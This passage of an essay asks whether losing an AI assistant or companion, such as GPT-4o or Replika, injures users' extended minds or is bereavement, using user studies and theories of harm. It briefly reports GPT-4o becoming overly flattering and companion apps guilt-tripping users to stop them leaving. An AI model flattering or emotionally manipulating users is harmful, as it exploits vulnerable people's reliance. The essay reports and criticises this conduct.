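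None of these studies specifically tested people with ADHD, a brain injury or dementia, and none took away participants' own stored notes. The users who would lose the most may therefore be affected quite differently from the students, doctors and programmers who took part.

Deskilling is a minor worry for Samir, who has a memory impairment and uses a reminder app, because he could remember few appointments before he had the app. Losing the app's help is a much greater worry, because without it he may miss nearly all of them. He could also take longer to readjust than the Italian programmers did, since learning to use a new app requires memory. Someone with ADHD might be able to plan a day unaided, but only with an effort that leaves little energy for carrying out the plan. A test that counted correct answers would not measure that effort.

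Such people would be hard to study the way Liu and colleagues studied theirs, because nobody should switch off Samir's reminders without warning to see whether he forgets his medicine. Researchers could instead follow people whose app is shutting down anyway, count their missed appointments before the closure, in the first week after it and some months later, and compare them with people whose app keeps running.

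Such a study would also have to count lost records, like Teresa's bookings, which tests of ability don't measure and practice can't restore.

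## Is losing an AI used for emotional support a cognitive injury?

Researchers have tested whether people can still do fractions, write essays or spot growths in the bowel after losing AI help. Many people also use AI to manage their feelings, and the effect of losing that help is harder to test. Suppose Gwen works in a hospital emergency department and comes home too wound up to sleep. Each night she spends twenty minutes telling a chatbot about her shift and answering its questions, and by the end she is calm enough to go to bed. Then the company withdraws the model, and she lies awake until three.

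Gwen remembers and plans as well as she did before. But regulating emotion is a mental capacity too, and some brain injuries damage it. If the chatbot was part of how she regulated her emotions, withdrawing it might have damaged that capacity.

### How emotions could extend outside the head

In *Extending the extended mind*, Colombetti and Roberts (2014) argue that anyone who thinks beliefs can extend outside the head should think that emotions can too. Their view, extended affectivity, covers moods and lasting emotional tendencies as well as passing emotions. They don't defend the extended mind itself, so readers who rejected the claim about Otto's notebook have no reason to accept the claim about emotions.

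Colombetti and Roberts give the example of Eve, who resents her parents and records their offences in a diary. Rereading it makes her angry again, even in periods when she hardly sees them. Without it she might forget much of what they did and come to feel more warmly towards them. The diary is always available, she can easily consult it, and she believes what she reads there. If she went over the same complaints in her head, we would call her resentful, so Colombetti and Roberts conclude that the diary is part of her resentment. Another example is Reinier, a gloomy man who keeps a notebook of cheerful sayings and his own successes, and reads it whenever his mood dips. With practice he becomes a more cheerful person, and they count the notebook as part of his new temperament.

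Kim Sterelny objected that emotions are felt in the body and a notebook feels nothing. Colombetti and Roberts reply that the notebook doesn't have to feel anything, as long as the person and the notebook together do what an emotional tendency does. They also consider whether only Eve's and Reinier's beliefs extend, and these beliefs then cause feelings inside them as usual. In reply, they change the example so that Reinier's notebook holds only encouragements like "keep it up!", which are neither true nor false, or so that he squeezes a stress ball instead. Neither version has an outside belief that could explain his better mood. But it is easier to believe that a stress ball calms Reinier than that it is part of his temperament, so this version also makes it more attractive to say that the object only affects his feelings.

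Colombetti and Roberts use a different argument for passing emotions, based on feedback. In their example, a jazz saxophonist is grieving for her best friend. Her grief affects what she plays, and what she plays affects how the grief feels and what she plays next. They suggest that the musician and the instrument together produce the emotion. They are less sure that the conscious feeling extends, because Andy Clark, for one, thinks that only the brain can bring information together fast enough to produce experience. Even if he is right, they say, nobody could explain how her grief developed as she played without mentioning the saxophone. That is true, but an embedded theorist could also accept it.

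In *Extended Emotions*, Krueger and Szanto try to distinguish resources that extend a person's emotions from those that only influence them. They use a test from the philosopher Robert Wilson, which requires that the person and the resource be reliably connected, affect each other, and together achieve something neither could alone. The candles Inga lights after a hard day soothe her, but they fail the test because her mood doesn't affect them. The saxophone passes, and Krueger and Szanto think listening to recorded music can too, because people change the track or the volume in response to how the music makes them feel.

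Gwen's chatbot seems to pass. She uses it every night, each message depends on the one before, and she reaches a calm that she doesn't reach by herself. A recording of rainfall would be more like the candles.

Krueger and Szanto also think that one person can be part of another's emotional life in this way. Babies can't yet settle themselves, so a parent sings, strokes and smiles, adjusting to how the baby responds, and the two do the calming together. For adults, they use the philosopher Max Scheler's example of a father and mother who stand beside their child's body, feel each other's sobs, and experience the grief as "ours". Gwen's conversations are more like the baby's case than the grieving parents', because she needs the chatbot only to respond in a way that settles her, not to share her feelings.

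If Gwen phoned her sister every night instead, the sister would pass the test too. If the sister then grew tired of the calls and stopped answering, Gwen would lose something that had been regulating her emotions, but few people would say that her sister had injured her mind. A parent who abandoned a baby would do far more damage, because the baby has no other way to calm down. So how badly losing the chatbot affects Gwen depends more on how well she can calm herself without it than on how closely the two were connected.

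Colombetti and Krueger's *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* makes the more modest claim that objects and other people are scaffolds for emotion. Gwen still lies awake until three if the AI was a scaffold for her emotions rather than part of her mind.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, so a large number of people lost the same model at once. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026).

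Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred the older model's conversational style.

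GPT-4o's return was only partial. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone like Gwen could therefore have lost GPT-4o in the emotional conversations she wanted it for, while still being able to use it for other subjects.

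On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Bye and Kuhlmann give an estimate of 800,000 users affected.

### What users said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% expressed reliance on it as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency. About 6% expressed both. More than half contained none of the ten themes.

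Most of the posts behind the 13% figure were about something other than losing help with work. Lai's instrumental group includes 143 posts about feeling respected, validated or understood, and only 55 about productivity. One of the 55 came from someone who had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

Only one post in the collection showed over-reliance on GPT-4o for making decisions, so hardly anyone was complaining that they had become worse at thinking. Some may have become worse without noticing, just as the Turkish pupils wrongly thought the chatbot hadn't affected their learning. People may also be less willing to say on X that they can't make decisions than that they miss a friend.

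In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90% of them from X. Naito and GPT-5 each sorted the posts into categories, and Naito settled the disagreements. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships. That may be part of it, but the two groups may also use X differently. Nearly a third of the English posts went into a leftover category, often because they were memes or in-jokes. Naito also gave each post only one category and chose the more emotional one when in doubt, so a user who missed both a friend and a nightly routine would probably have counted only as missing a friend. Only eight of the 150 posts went into the category for habits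 and effects on daily life.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined each category and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, apply the definitions. Of the posts with enough content to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards at most two kinds of reason.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
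|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% |
| Interaction style and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared working history | 11% |

The first row may mix bereavement with damage to extended minds, because Wu's first category also includes emotional support and a sense of safety. A post saying "I can't calm down without it" could be counted there along with "I miss my best friend". The two categories also overlap, since 63% of the posts about personalised support also mentioned trust or the relationship. Many users evidently didn't separate the help from the AI that provided it. The ratio of more than three to one between the first and last rows is therefore not a reliable comparison of bereavement with damage to extended minds.

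### What the posts can't show

People who use the hashtag #keep4o mostly want to keep GPT-4o. Those who switched happily to GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and those who suffered in private don't appear in the data. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, and the ten busiest accounts in Lai's collection wrote 28% of the posts.

People also write differently when they have an audience. Lai points out that users may have exaggerated their grief or outrage for effect. Someone who expects ridicule may instead complain about lost features and not mention that they cried. Wu therefore treats the posts as evidence of the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their full motives.

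Using a model to classify the posts also adds uncertainty. Wu checked the categories of reasons on a sample of 200 posts by comparing one human reader's labels with the majority label from five language models. Agreement was 0.62 for trust and relational continuity and 0.52 for personalised support, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough to show that both reasons were common, but small differences between categories mean little.

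Even perfect classification couldn't show whether anyone had become worse at managing their emotions. A model can classify a post as expressing despair, but the post doesn't record how the writer's sleep changed between July and Christmas.

### Soulmate and Replika

Smaller companion apps had closed or changed before GPT-4o did. In September 2023, the owners of an app called Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before shutting it down (Al-Sibai, *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*). Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, got ethical approval for a study within about a day and put open-ended questions to 58 users in the days around the closure (*Deletion, departure, death*, 2024). Most described the closure as a death, either literally or as a metaphor.

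Banks told Scientific American that the users knew the chatbot wasn't a real person but said their feelings about the connection were real. According to Syracuse University, where Banks works, a few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Banks's participants had volunteered after seeing a request on a forum, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to take part.

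Most of them coped by recreating their companion's personality on another platform, often planning this with the companion before the closure. This is closer to what Otto might do if he had a week to copy out his notebook than to anything people can do for a friend who has died. But many GPT-4o users thought their companion couldn't survive a move. One wrote, in a post Lai quotes, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

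In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, and users lost the intimate conversations they were used to having with their AI companions. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the change as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They also found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. This prediction fits what De Freitas (2024) reported in a seminar on the same research, though people aren't always good at predicting how they will feel. After the update, he said, users thought their companion's identity had come to an end, even though the app still worked.

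*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users called their changed companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The last word refers to brain damage, and users applied it to Replika rather than themselves.

### Bereavement and injury

Most of the emotional accounts in these studies describe losing someone, usually a friend or partner, whereas the extended view implies that the user lost part of herself. That would be an injury, which leaves a person less able to do something. A bereaved person has lost something she loved, but her mind may be working perfectly well, and we would expect it to grieve.

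Bereavement and cognitive injury can each happen without the other. A man whose old dog dies may cry for weeks and still work, sleep and keep his temper as well as ever. Reinier won't mourn his notebook if a cleaner throws it away, but he may sink back into gloom within a month. The grief expressed under #keep4o is therefore good evidence of bereavement but poor evidence of injury, and users who didn't grieve may still have lost something important.

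Both can also happen together. When a woman's husband used to talk her through her panic attacks and he dies, she loses both him and the only thing that stopped the attacks. Her grief may ease over the next two years while the attacks continue. Krueger and Szanto's account allows for both losses, since another person can be part of how someone regulates her emotions and still be a separate person. One of the GPT-4o users Lai quotes described the model in much this way: "He brings me comfort and calms me down".

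The extended view fits these users less well if it relies on the original conditions for Otto's notebook. Otto doesn't argue with his notebook or wonder about its mood, but people who think of a chatbot as someone may disagree with it, forgive it or worry about it. People don't normally treat their own memory this way. An argument from feedback works better here because it doesn't require users to automatically accept everything the chatbot says. It would make the nightly exchange part of how Gwen calms down, but it wouldn't show that the companion she imagines is part of her.

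We could tell Gwen's two losses apart by offering her another chatbot that was just as good at calming people, if one existed. If she used it and slept, but still missed the old one, she would have regained her way of calming down and would still be bereaved. If she couldn't bear to talk to a substitute, the bereavement would be keeping her from regaining that ability. The second outcome may be common among people who, like Rui's friend, think only one model will do.

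We also risk counting the same suffering twice. People often sleep badly after a death, but we don't usually say they have suffered a sleep injury as well as a bereavement. If Gwen lies awake for a week because she is sad about the chatbot, that is part of her grief. If she is no longer sad after three months but still can't settle down after a shift, her loss goes beyond grief.

Some of the losses fit neither description. One user complained to OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A person could make that complaint without having loved GPT-4o or needed it to get to sleep. In Lai's collection, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they weren't clearly more likely to use the language of grief. In Wu's study, about a third of the posts that gave users' rights as a reason gave no other reason. These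 users objected to how OpenAI treated them, and they would still have objected if GPT-5 had been better in every way.

The owner of the creative business lost a working method and perhaps some income. Other people simply disliked GPT-5's manner, as they might dislike a new manager's. A few of the demands Wu collected concerned the AI's rights and welfare rather than a loss to the user.

The way the relationship ends can also hurt people. One user, whose post Lai quotes, called the model Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of *"Death" of a Chatbot* on OpenAI's community forum, people who don't know whether a companion has really gone may suffer "ambiguous loss" and keep trying to get it back. GPT-4o's users had good reason to be unsure, since OpenAI removed the model, brought it back, switched emotional conversations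 to other models and then removed it again. Users generally felt more closure when they chose the ending themselves.

### Was the reliance unhealthy?

OpenAI considered some of this attachment unhealthy. As Wu recounts, in August 2025 it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It had already reversed an update to GPT-4o that April because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In November, a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. If GPT-4o encouraged people to rely on it in ways that were bad for them, withdrawing it might be more like stopping a harmful prescription than causing an injury. Gwen, for example, might sleep badly for a month but then sleep better for years.

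Some companies deliberately encourage such reliance. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by De Freitas on how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Some replied with messages like "Please don't leave, I need you!", some ignored the farewell, and some implied that the user needed permission to go. Five of the six companies studied used such tactics, and each kind kept people chatting longer. Participants said that some of the more aggressive replies left them angry, guilty or uneasy. The study shows that a company can partly cause a user's attachment, but it covered only companion apps, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT behaved the same way.

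Sixth Tone reports that from 15 July 2026, China banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". On the same day, ByteDance and Alibaba removed the companion features from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's large chatbots. Users who had become attached to their companions lost them, although the rules were aimed at companies.

Many users of GPT-4o rejected the diagnosis. About 13% of the posts in which Wu found a specific demand contained objections to how others portrayed users or their relationships with AI, for instance as addiction or delusion. Bye and Kuhlmann defend these users. They argue that when users described what they had lost, others treated the description as a symptom of dependency instead of considering whether it was accurate, and that any further protest then seemed to confirm the diagnosis. They also say that some isolated people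 have no friend to talk to instead of an AI, so their alternative is "silence".

Bye and Kuhlmann are right that a strong reaction to a loss doesn't prove that the attachment was unhealthy, or we would have to say the same of every grieving widow. Banks's interviews are also evidence against the claim that users are deluded. But people can rely on something too much while understanding what it is, as some gamblers do even though they know the odds.

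OpenAI's phrase doesn't settle the matter for any particular user either. The company criticised "unhealthy levels" of reliance, so some levels may be healthy, and it had a new model to promote. To judge Gwen's case, we would want to know whether she still sees her friends, whether she can get to sleep when the app is down, and whether the conversations help her face the next shift or only put off her dread of it. Lai, Naito and Wu couldn't learn this from posts.

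Even if her reliance was unhealthy, ending it suddenly could hurt her. Someone who has taken sleeping pills for years may be better off without them, but a doctor who stopped them overnight could do damage. *“Death” of a Chatbot* similarly holds that ending AI companions isn't harmful in itself and is often essential, but that cutting users off without help can be traumatic. It calls Character.AI's ban on under-18s a much-needed intervention, but also counts it among the safety measures that caused harm.

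Unhealthy reliance may also mean that the injury happened before the service closed. Suppose Gwen used to settle herself after work by running or writing in a diary, and two years of nightly chats have left her unable to do so. Then the closure only revealed the damage, and going without the chatbot might even be how she recovers. But if nothing had worked for her before the chatbot, it makes little sense to call her reliance unhealthy just because she can't sleep without it, since we don't say that about people who can't read without their glasses.

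## Does a replacement model undo the loss?

Someone who breaks her glasses can buy another pair and read as well as before, but she can't buy a new part for her brain. An AI assistant seems more like the glasses. Teresa could have signed up for another assistant within minutes on the morning hers closed, perhaps one with a better model, so the closure may look more like an interruption than an injury.

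*The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) has an example that supports this objection. If someone destroys your phone but you own another with exactly the same information, you suffer a brief nuisance at most. Comparing that with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, would be extreme.

Whether a replacement undoes the loss depends partly on how soon it works. Heinrichs distinguishes replacing an aid mid-task from replacing it in the long term. If he were counting how often Aristotle used a word and someone quickly swapped his copy for another edition, open at the same place, he would hardly hesitate. A person who multiplies with pencil and paper could use ten-sided dice instead, but only after some practice. Teresa's new assistant is more like the dice. It can't tell her where she is due at noon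 today, though in a few months she may rely on it as much as she did on the old one.

### Bionic limbs and adapted brains

Carter and Palermos answer the objection by imagining bionic limbs that work as well as natural ones. If anything replaceable were mere property, an attack in which a man lost his leg would then count only as property damage, which they find disturbing.

They are right about the attack, but their reply concerns the kind of wrong he suffered, not how much he lost. If he leaves the clinic that evening with a leg as good as the old one, he is still the victim of an assault, but he isn't disabled. Retiring a model isn't an assault, so this reply doesn't help Teresa much.

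Carter and Palermos also point out that using a device fluently involves changes in the user's brain, so a replacement has to work with a brain that is still adapted to the old device. They predict that people will one day need "technotherapy", which could be as long and distressing as physiotherapy after an accident. They concede that recovery was much easier with the technology of their day, when a new laptop could run exactly like the old one within a few hours if its owner had backed up the software online.

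That concession doesn't cover Teresa. The owner of the broken laptop can reload the software onto another machine. Teresa still has her phone, but the model ran on the company's computers, so no backup of her phone contains it. Carter and Palermos themselves say that easy backups only move the problem online, because an attack on the account or the backup would still do the damage.

### What would restore each part of an assistant

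Neil Levy pointed out that Otto could replace his notebook but not what he had written in it. In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2018) explains that stealing the notebook would be so serious because it holds Otto's memories and beliefs. An assistant contains more than notes, however, and whatever restores one part of it may not restore another.

Teresa's stored memories and files are the easiest part to save. If the company lets her export them, she can give them to a new assistant and ask about Friday's booking. But the export may be incomplete, or so badly organised that the new assistant misses the relevant entry. If the company deletes everything, she can phone her customers for the addresses, but nobody else has the costings she worked out with the assistant.

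The model's manner and abilities are harder to preserve. A successor may write better letters in a style she dislikes, or plan a wedding well but in a different order. She would need the old model to get the old behaviour back. Some providers keep fixed versions available to software developers after changing the version in their own app, but these may not be the versions people were used to. Wu reports that developers could use the updated version of GPT-4o under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the March 2025 update that ChatGPT users had got used to.

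Publishing a model's weights would give users more security, because anyone with suitable computers could keep running the model after the company stops. But the weights don't include Teresa's notes, the software that searched them, or the company's hidden instructions to the model. She would also need somebody to set it all up.

A user whose AI model is replaced keeps her learned habits, but they may no longer work. Clowes and colleagues imagine an app that takes weeks to master. Its designers then release an upgrade that can do everything the old version did but requires different steps for some functions, and the user becomes slower and clumsier, at least for a while. Keeping the old version unchanged would spare her this, though perhaps not forever. Clowes and colleagues point out that many apps depend on other online services, and an app that doesn't change with those services may stop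 working.

| What is offered | Stored memories and files | The model's manner and abilities | The user's learned habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor from the same provider | Kept, if the provider carries them over | Changed, for better or worse | Partly useful, partly to be relearned |
| An export tool | Restored, if the export is complete and a new assistant can search it | Not restored | Little help, apart from saved prompts |
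| A fixed older version | Restored only if her notes survive too | Restored, if it is the version she used | Useful again at once |
| Open weights | Not restored without an export | Largely restored, if someone runs the model with similar instructions | Mostly useful, once she has learned a new interface |

Teresa may not need anything that resembles the old assistant. Drayson and Clark, in *Augmentation, agency, and the spreading of the mental state*, discuss two approaches to rehabilitation after brain damage. Restorative treatment tries to repair the damaged network in the brain, such as by having the patient memorise longer and longer lists. Compensatory treatment achieves the same result by other means, such as a notebook. They cite research in which people with impaired attention, prompted by a pager, performed important activities as well as people without the impairment. The pager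 worked even though it is nothing like a healthy attention system. Similarly, a paper diary might let Teresa keep track of her appointments again, though it wouldn't draft her letters.

A replacement can offer more help overall and still suit the person badly. Drayson and Clark describe people with Alzheimer's disease in St Louis who lived alone successfully, although their scores on standard tests suggested that they couldn't. Their homes were full of labels, captioned photographs and notes about what to do and when, with pans and chequebooks kept in plain view. Drayson and Clark suggest that moving such a person into a hospital could be like inflicting new brain damage. A hospital has trained staff, but the patient no longer knows where anything is. The comparison may overstate the effect of the move, because people often go into hospital when they are already getting worse. But someone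 who managed with her own labels would plausibly manage less well without them, however good the nurses are.

### Were GPT-4o's successors colder?

Many people who lost GPT-4o had a successor in the same app but said it was no replacement because it was cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist designed 14 conversations, each with ten user messages written in advance. Eight were about mental health, and in the other six the user treats the AI as a companion. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies, and had a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

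Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the score for crisis detection, which means recognising signs of danger and responding appropriately, rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. The score for advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

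The gaps were much wider at particular moments. In one conversation, a 17-year-old in distress mentions a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Each conversation was run only five times per model, but the scores suggest that GPT-4o was more likely to miss a crisis and GPT-5-mini more likely to say too much.

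Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered the occasional one that made them feel perfectly understood. Their figures give this little support, since GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They argue that few people could have become fond of o4-mini because few chatted with it. They also suggest that GPT-4o's steady refusal to give medical advice may have come across as care. Either explanation could be right, but they didn't ask any users.

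The test may also have been unable to detect coldness. Keeman and Keeman instructed all three models to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in how warm they were by default. They used OpenAI's interface for developers, so the models had no stored memories of a user and none of ChatGPT's own instructions. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the full GPT-5. The user's messages were fixed, so a reply that would have made a real person close the app had no effect on the rest of the conversation. The typical empathy score was 9 out of 10 for every model, which left little room for any of them to score higher than the others. Keeman and Keeman hadn't yet compared the scores with human experts' ratings, and one of them founded the company that runs the scoring system.

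The study is therefore weak evidence that people who called the successors cold were wrong. They may have been describing a change in humour, rhythm or length, which the empathy score wasn't designed to measure, or they may have missed a model that knew their history. The study is better evidence against the stronger claim that newer models can't recognise and acknowledge feelings. Gwen, who used to talk to a chatbot after her hospital shifts, has some reason to try a successor, but she would have to try it to find out whether she could sleep afterwards. For the 17-year-old, a model that seemed colder might still be safer to talk to.

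### Changes under an unchanged name

People can look for a replacement only if they know they have lost something. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it might switch models in sensitive conversations, but anyone who missed the announcement could have kept selecting GPT-4o without knowing that another model was writing some of the replies. Wu notes that users usually can't see the settings that determine an answer and have to work out from the answers whether anything has changed. Access to a fixed older version doesn't help in sensitive conversations if the system sends them to a different model.

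Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-4o was erratic at spotting crises, which suggests why a company might do this. But Nick Turley described the affected conversations as involving "sensitive and emotional topics", which include far more than emergencies. Gwen's nightly account of a bad shift is emotional, though usually nobody is in danger.

A user who doesn't know about a change may also blame herself for its effects. Clowes and colleagues discuss Anna, an architect who designs buildings with a computer program. If the program changed radically, she might begin to doubt abilities she had always considered her own. Similarly, if Teresa's letters got worse, she might assume that she had become worse at writing them.

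Some unannounced changes are welcome, however. In another of their examples, a woman wears a display that gives her facts about women's basketball, and the manufacturer fixes an error that had been giving her wrong answers, so she loses nothing she wanted to keep. The flattering update to GPT-4o, by contrast, was a change for the worse. Both the update and its reversal happened under the name GPT-4o, so users couldn't tell from the name which version they had.

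### When is the loss temporary?

The loss of an assistant is temporary if the person can soon get and learn to use a replacement that lets her do what she relied on the assistant for, about as well and with about as much effort. The replacement needn't be an AI system, and she needn't like it as much, because the test covers her abilities and not her attachments. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, nobody laments a dropped fork when there is another just like it, but a new pet doesn't make up for the old one. If Gwen sleeps after talking to a new chatbot, she has recovered her way of calming down, even if she still misses the old chatbot.

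A replacement model may restore some abilities but not others. With a good export and a capable new model, Teresa might regain all her abilities within a few weeks. Without the export, she would soon be drafting letters and handling new bookings as well as before, but she would keep missing old bookings until she had phoned every customer, and she might never recover her costings.

How long the loss lasts can also differ between people who lose the same product. Samir, whose memory is impaired, could download another reminder app as quickly as anyone, but he may not remember how to use it. If his daughter sets it up, enters his appointments and sits with him until he has the habit of checking it, his loss may last two weeks. If he has nobody to do this, the loss may be permanent.

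## Is withdrawal a harm, or only the end of a benefit?

The company could accept everything Teresa reports about her loss and still deny having harmed her. She ran her business without an assistant before the company offered her one, and then she had two good years with it. When the company closed the service, she lost an advantage she wouldn't have had without the company. An aunt who stops paying her nephew's rent disappoints him, but most of us wouldn't say she has harmed him.

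Teresa compares her life now with her life last month, while the provider compares it with her life before she signed up. They use different baselines, where a baseline is the state we compare a person's condition with to judge whether something harmed her. Philosophers disagree about which baseline is right, and some think harm doesn't depend on one.

### What makes an event harmful?

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone overall if things go worse for her than they would have without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) puts this in terms of possible worlds, asking whether the person is better off in the world most like ours in which the event doesn't happen. If the company had kept the service open, Teresa would have reached her noon appointment, so on this account the closure harmed her.

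The account gives odd results when something else was about to cause the same loss. Suppose the provider closed the service on Monday but would have gone bankrupt on Tuesday anyway. The closure then deprived Teresa of only one day's use, so on this account it hardly harmed her. A court met the same problem in *Dillon v. Twin States Gas and Electric Co.*, a New Hampshire case from 1932, in which a falling boy touched a power company's uninsulated wire and died of the shock. If the fall would have killed him anyway, the court reasoned, the wire had deprived him only of a life "too short to be given pecuniary allowance".

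Omissions are also a problem for the account. If a company could have given Teresa a free assistant ten years ago, and she would have been better off with it, the account seems to imply that the company harmed her by not providing it. Most people would say it only failed to help. Hanna defends the account but notes that the philosopher Ben Bradley, who summarises its attractions well, ultimately rejects it. Bradley recommends leaving the notion of harm out of moral theory. That would do little to excuse the provider, since we could still ask how much Teresa lost and whether the company had a good enough reason for withdrawing the assistant.

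The historical account of harm compares how a person is after an event with how she was before it. It easily explains why a company doesn't harm Teresa by not giving her the free assistant, since she is no worse off than before. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, favours this account, but thinks courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong.

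Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, discusses a case in which Harry is about to help you and somebody stops him. You are no worse off than before, so on the historical account nobody has harmed you. Shiffrin points out that if we count the lost prospect of Harry's help as a harm, we are comparing you with how you would have been, which is the counterfactual account.

Shiffrin thinks both accounts miss something about why harm matters. We usually have stronger reasons to prevent or relieve a harm than to provide, protect or maintain a benefit of similar size. This is hard to explain if harms and benefits are only steps down and up the same scale. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difficulty by scoring two people's wellbeing. One person is harmed because he ends up at 421 instead of 422, while the other benefits because he ends up at 0 instead of −5, even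 though he is far worse off.

On a noncomparative account, harm is a bad condition to be in, such as pain, whatever the alternative was. This seems to help Teresa's provider, because keeping an assistant running maintains a benefit. But Shiffrin allows that someone may identify with a benefit so strongly that losing it becomes a harm. A person who thinks of the assistant as part of herself might be an example.

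Defenders of noncomparative accounts have to say which conditions are bad. Elizabeth Harman lists states that are worse in some respect than a healthy bodily state, including disease, pain and premature death. Shiffrin objects that many harms don't affect health. Not knowing where one is due at noon, for example, isn't an illness. These accounts also have trouble with large losses that don't leave someone in a bad condition, as when a chess champion becomes an average club player.

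Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two approaches. On this account, a person suffers a harm if she is either worse off or badly off. This covers the chess champion, but it also counts a billionaire's small loss of money as a harm, which Shiffrin considers a weakness of comparative accounts.

None of this shows whether anyone has wronged Teresa. Joel Feinberg, who wrote about what the criminal law may punish, held that harm in the legal sense must also violate somebody's rights. An avalanche can harm a skier in the ordinary sense without violating anyone's rights.

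### A worked example

Suppose we could score how well a person plans her work from 0 to 100, and that we would call any score below 55 a bad condition. In this invented example, Ines scores 60 before she has an assistant and 90 with it. After a year of use, her unaided score has fallen to 50. The provider then withdraws the assistant and either leaves her without a replacement or provides a successor, with which she scores 80.

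| Account of harm | What we compare her score with | No replacement: score 50 | Successor: score 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 90, if the service would have continued | Worse by 40 | Worse by 10 |
| Historical, starting the day before withdrawal | 90 | Worse by 40 | Worse by 10 |
| Historical, starting before she had the assistant | 60 | Worse by 10 | Better by 20 |
| Noncomparative | The line at 55 | Harmed, because she is below it | Not harmed |
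| Hybrid | 90, and also the line at 55 | Harmed in both ways | Harmed, because she is worse off |

A company defending itself will point out that the successor leaves Ines 20 points above where she started, while Ines will point out that she has lost ten points since last week. The right comparison depends on what we are asking. If we ask what the withdrawal did to her, we should compare her score now with her score just before it, or with what she would have scored if the assistant had stayed, and both are 90. If we ask whether the whole episode, from signing up to losing the assistant, was good for her, we should compare her score now with the 60 she started with.

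For a year, Ines scored 30 points more with the assistant than she would have alone. If she gets no replacement and never recovers her old skill, she will score ten points less in every later year. After three years, those losses will cancel out the gain, and from then on she will be worse off overall than if she had never signed up. If practice brings her back to 60 within six months, she comes out well ahead. This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same in every year, which may not be true, since one missed hospital appointment could matter more than a year of slightly better planning.

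A single score also hides trade-offs. *What it means for an event to harm* discusses one definition on which an event harms a person to some extent if she would have been better off in some respect without it. A successor might raise Ines's overall score to 95 and still harm her in this limited way, for instance by losing her old notes.

Our reactions to these cases depend partly on wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One plan was certain to save 200 people, and 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain. A company that announces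 the end of a free trial may therefore provoke less anger than one that announces it is taking something away, even if users lose the same thing.

### Are users still better off than before?

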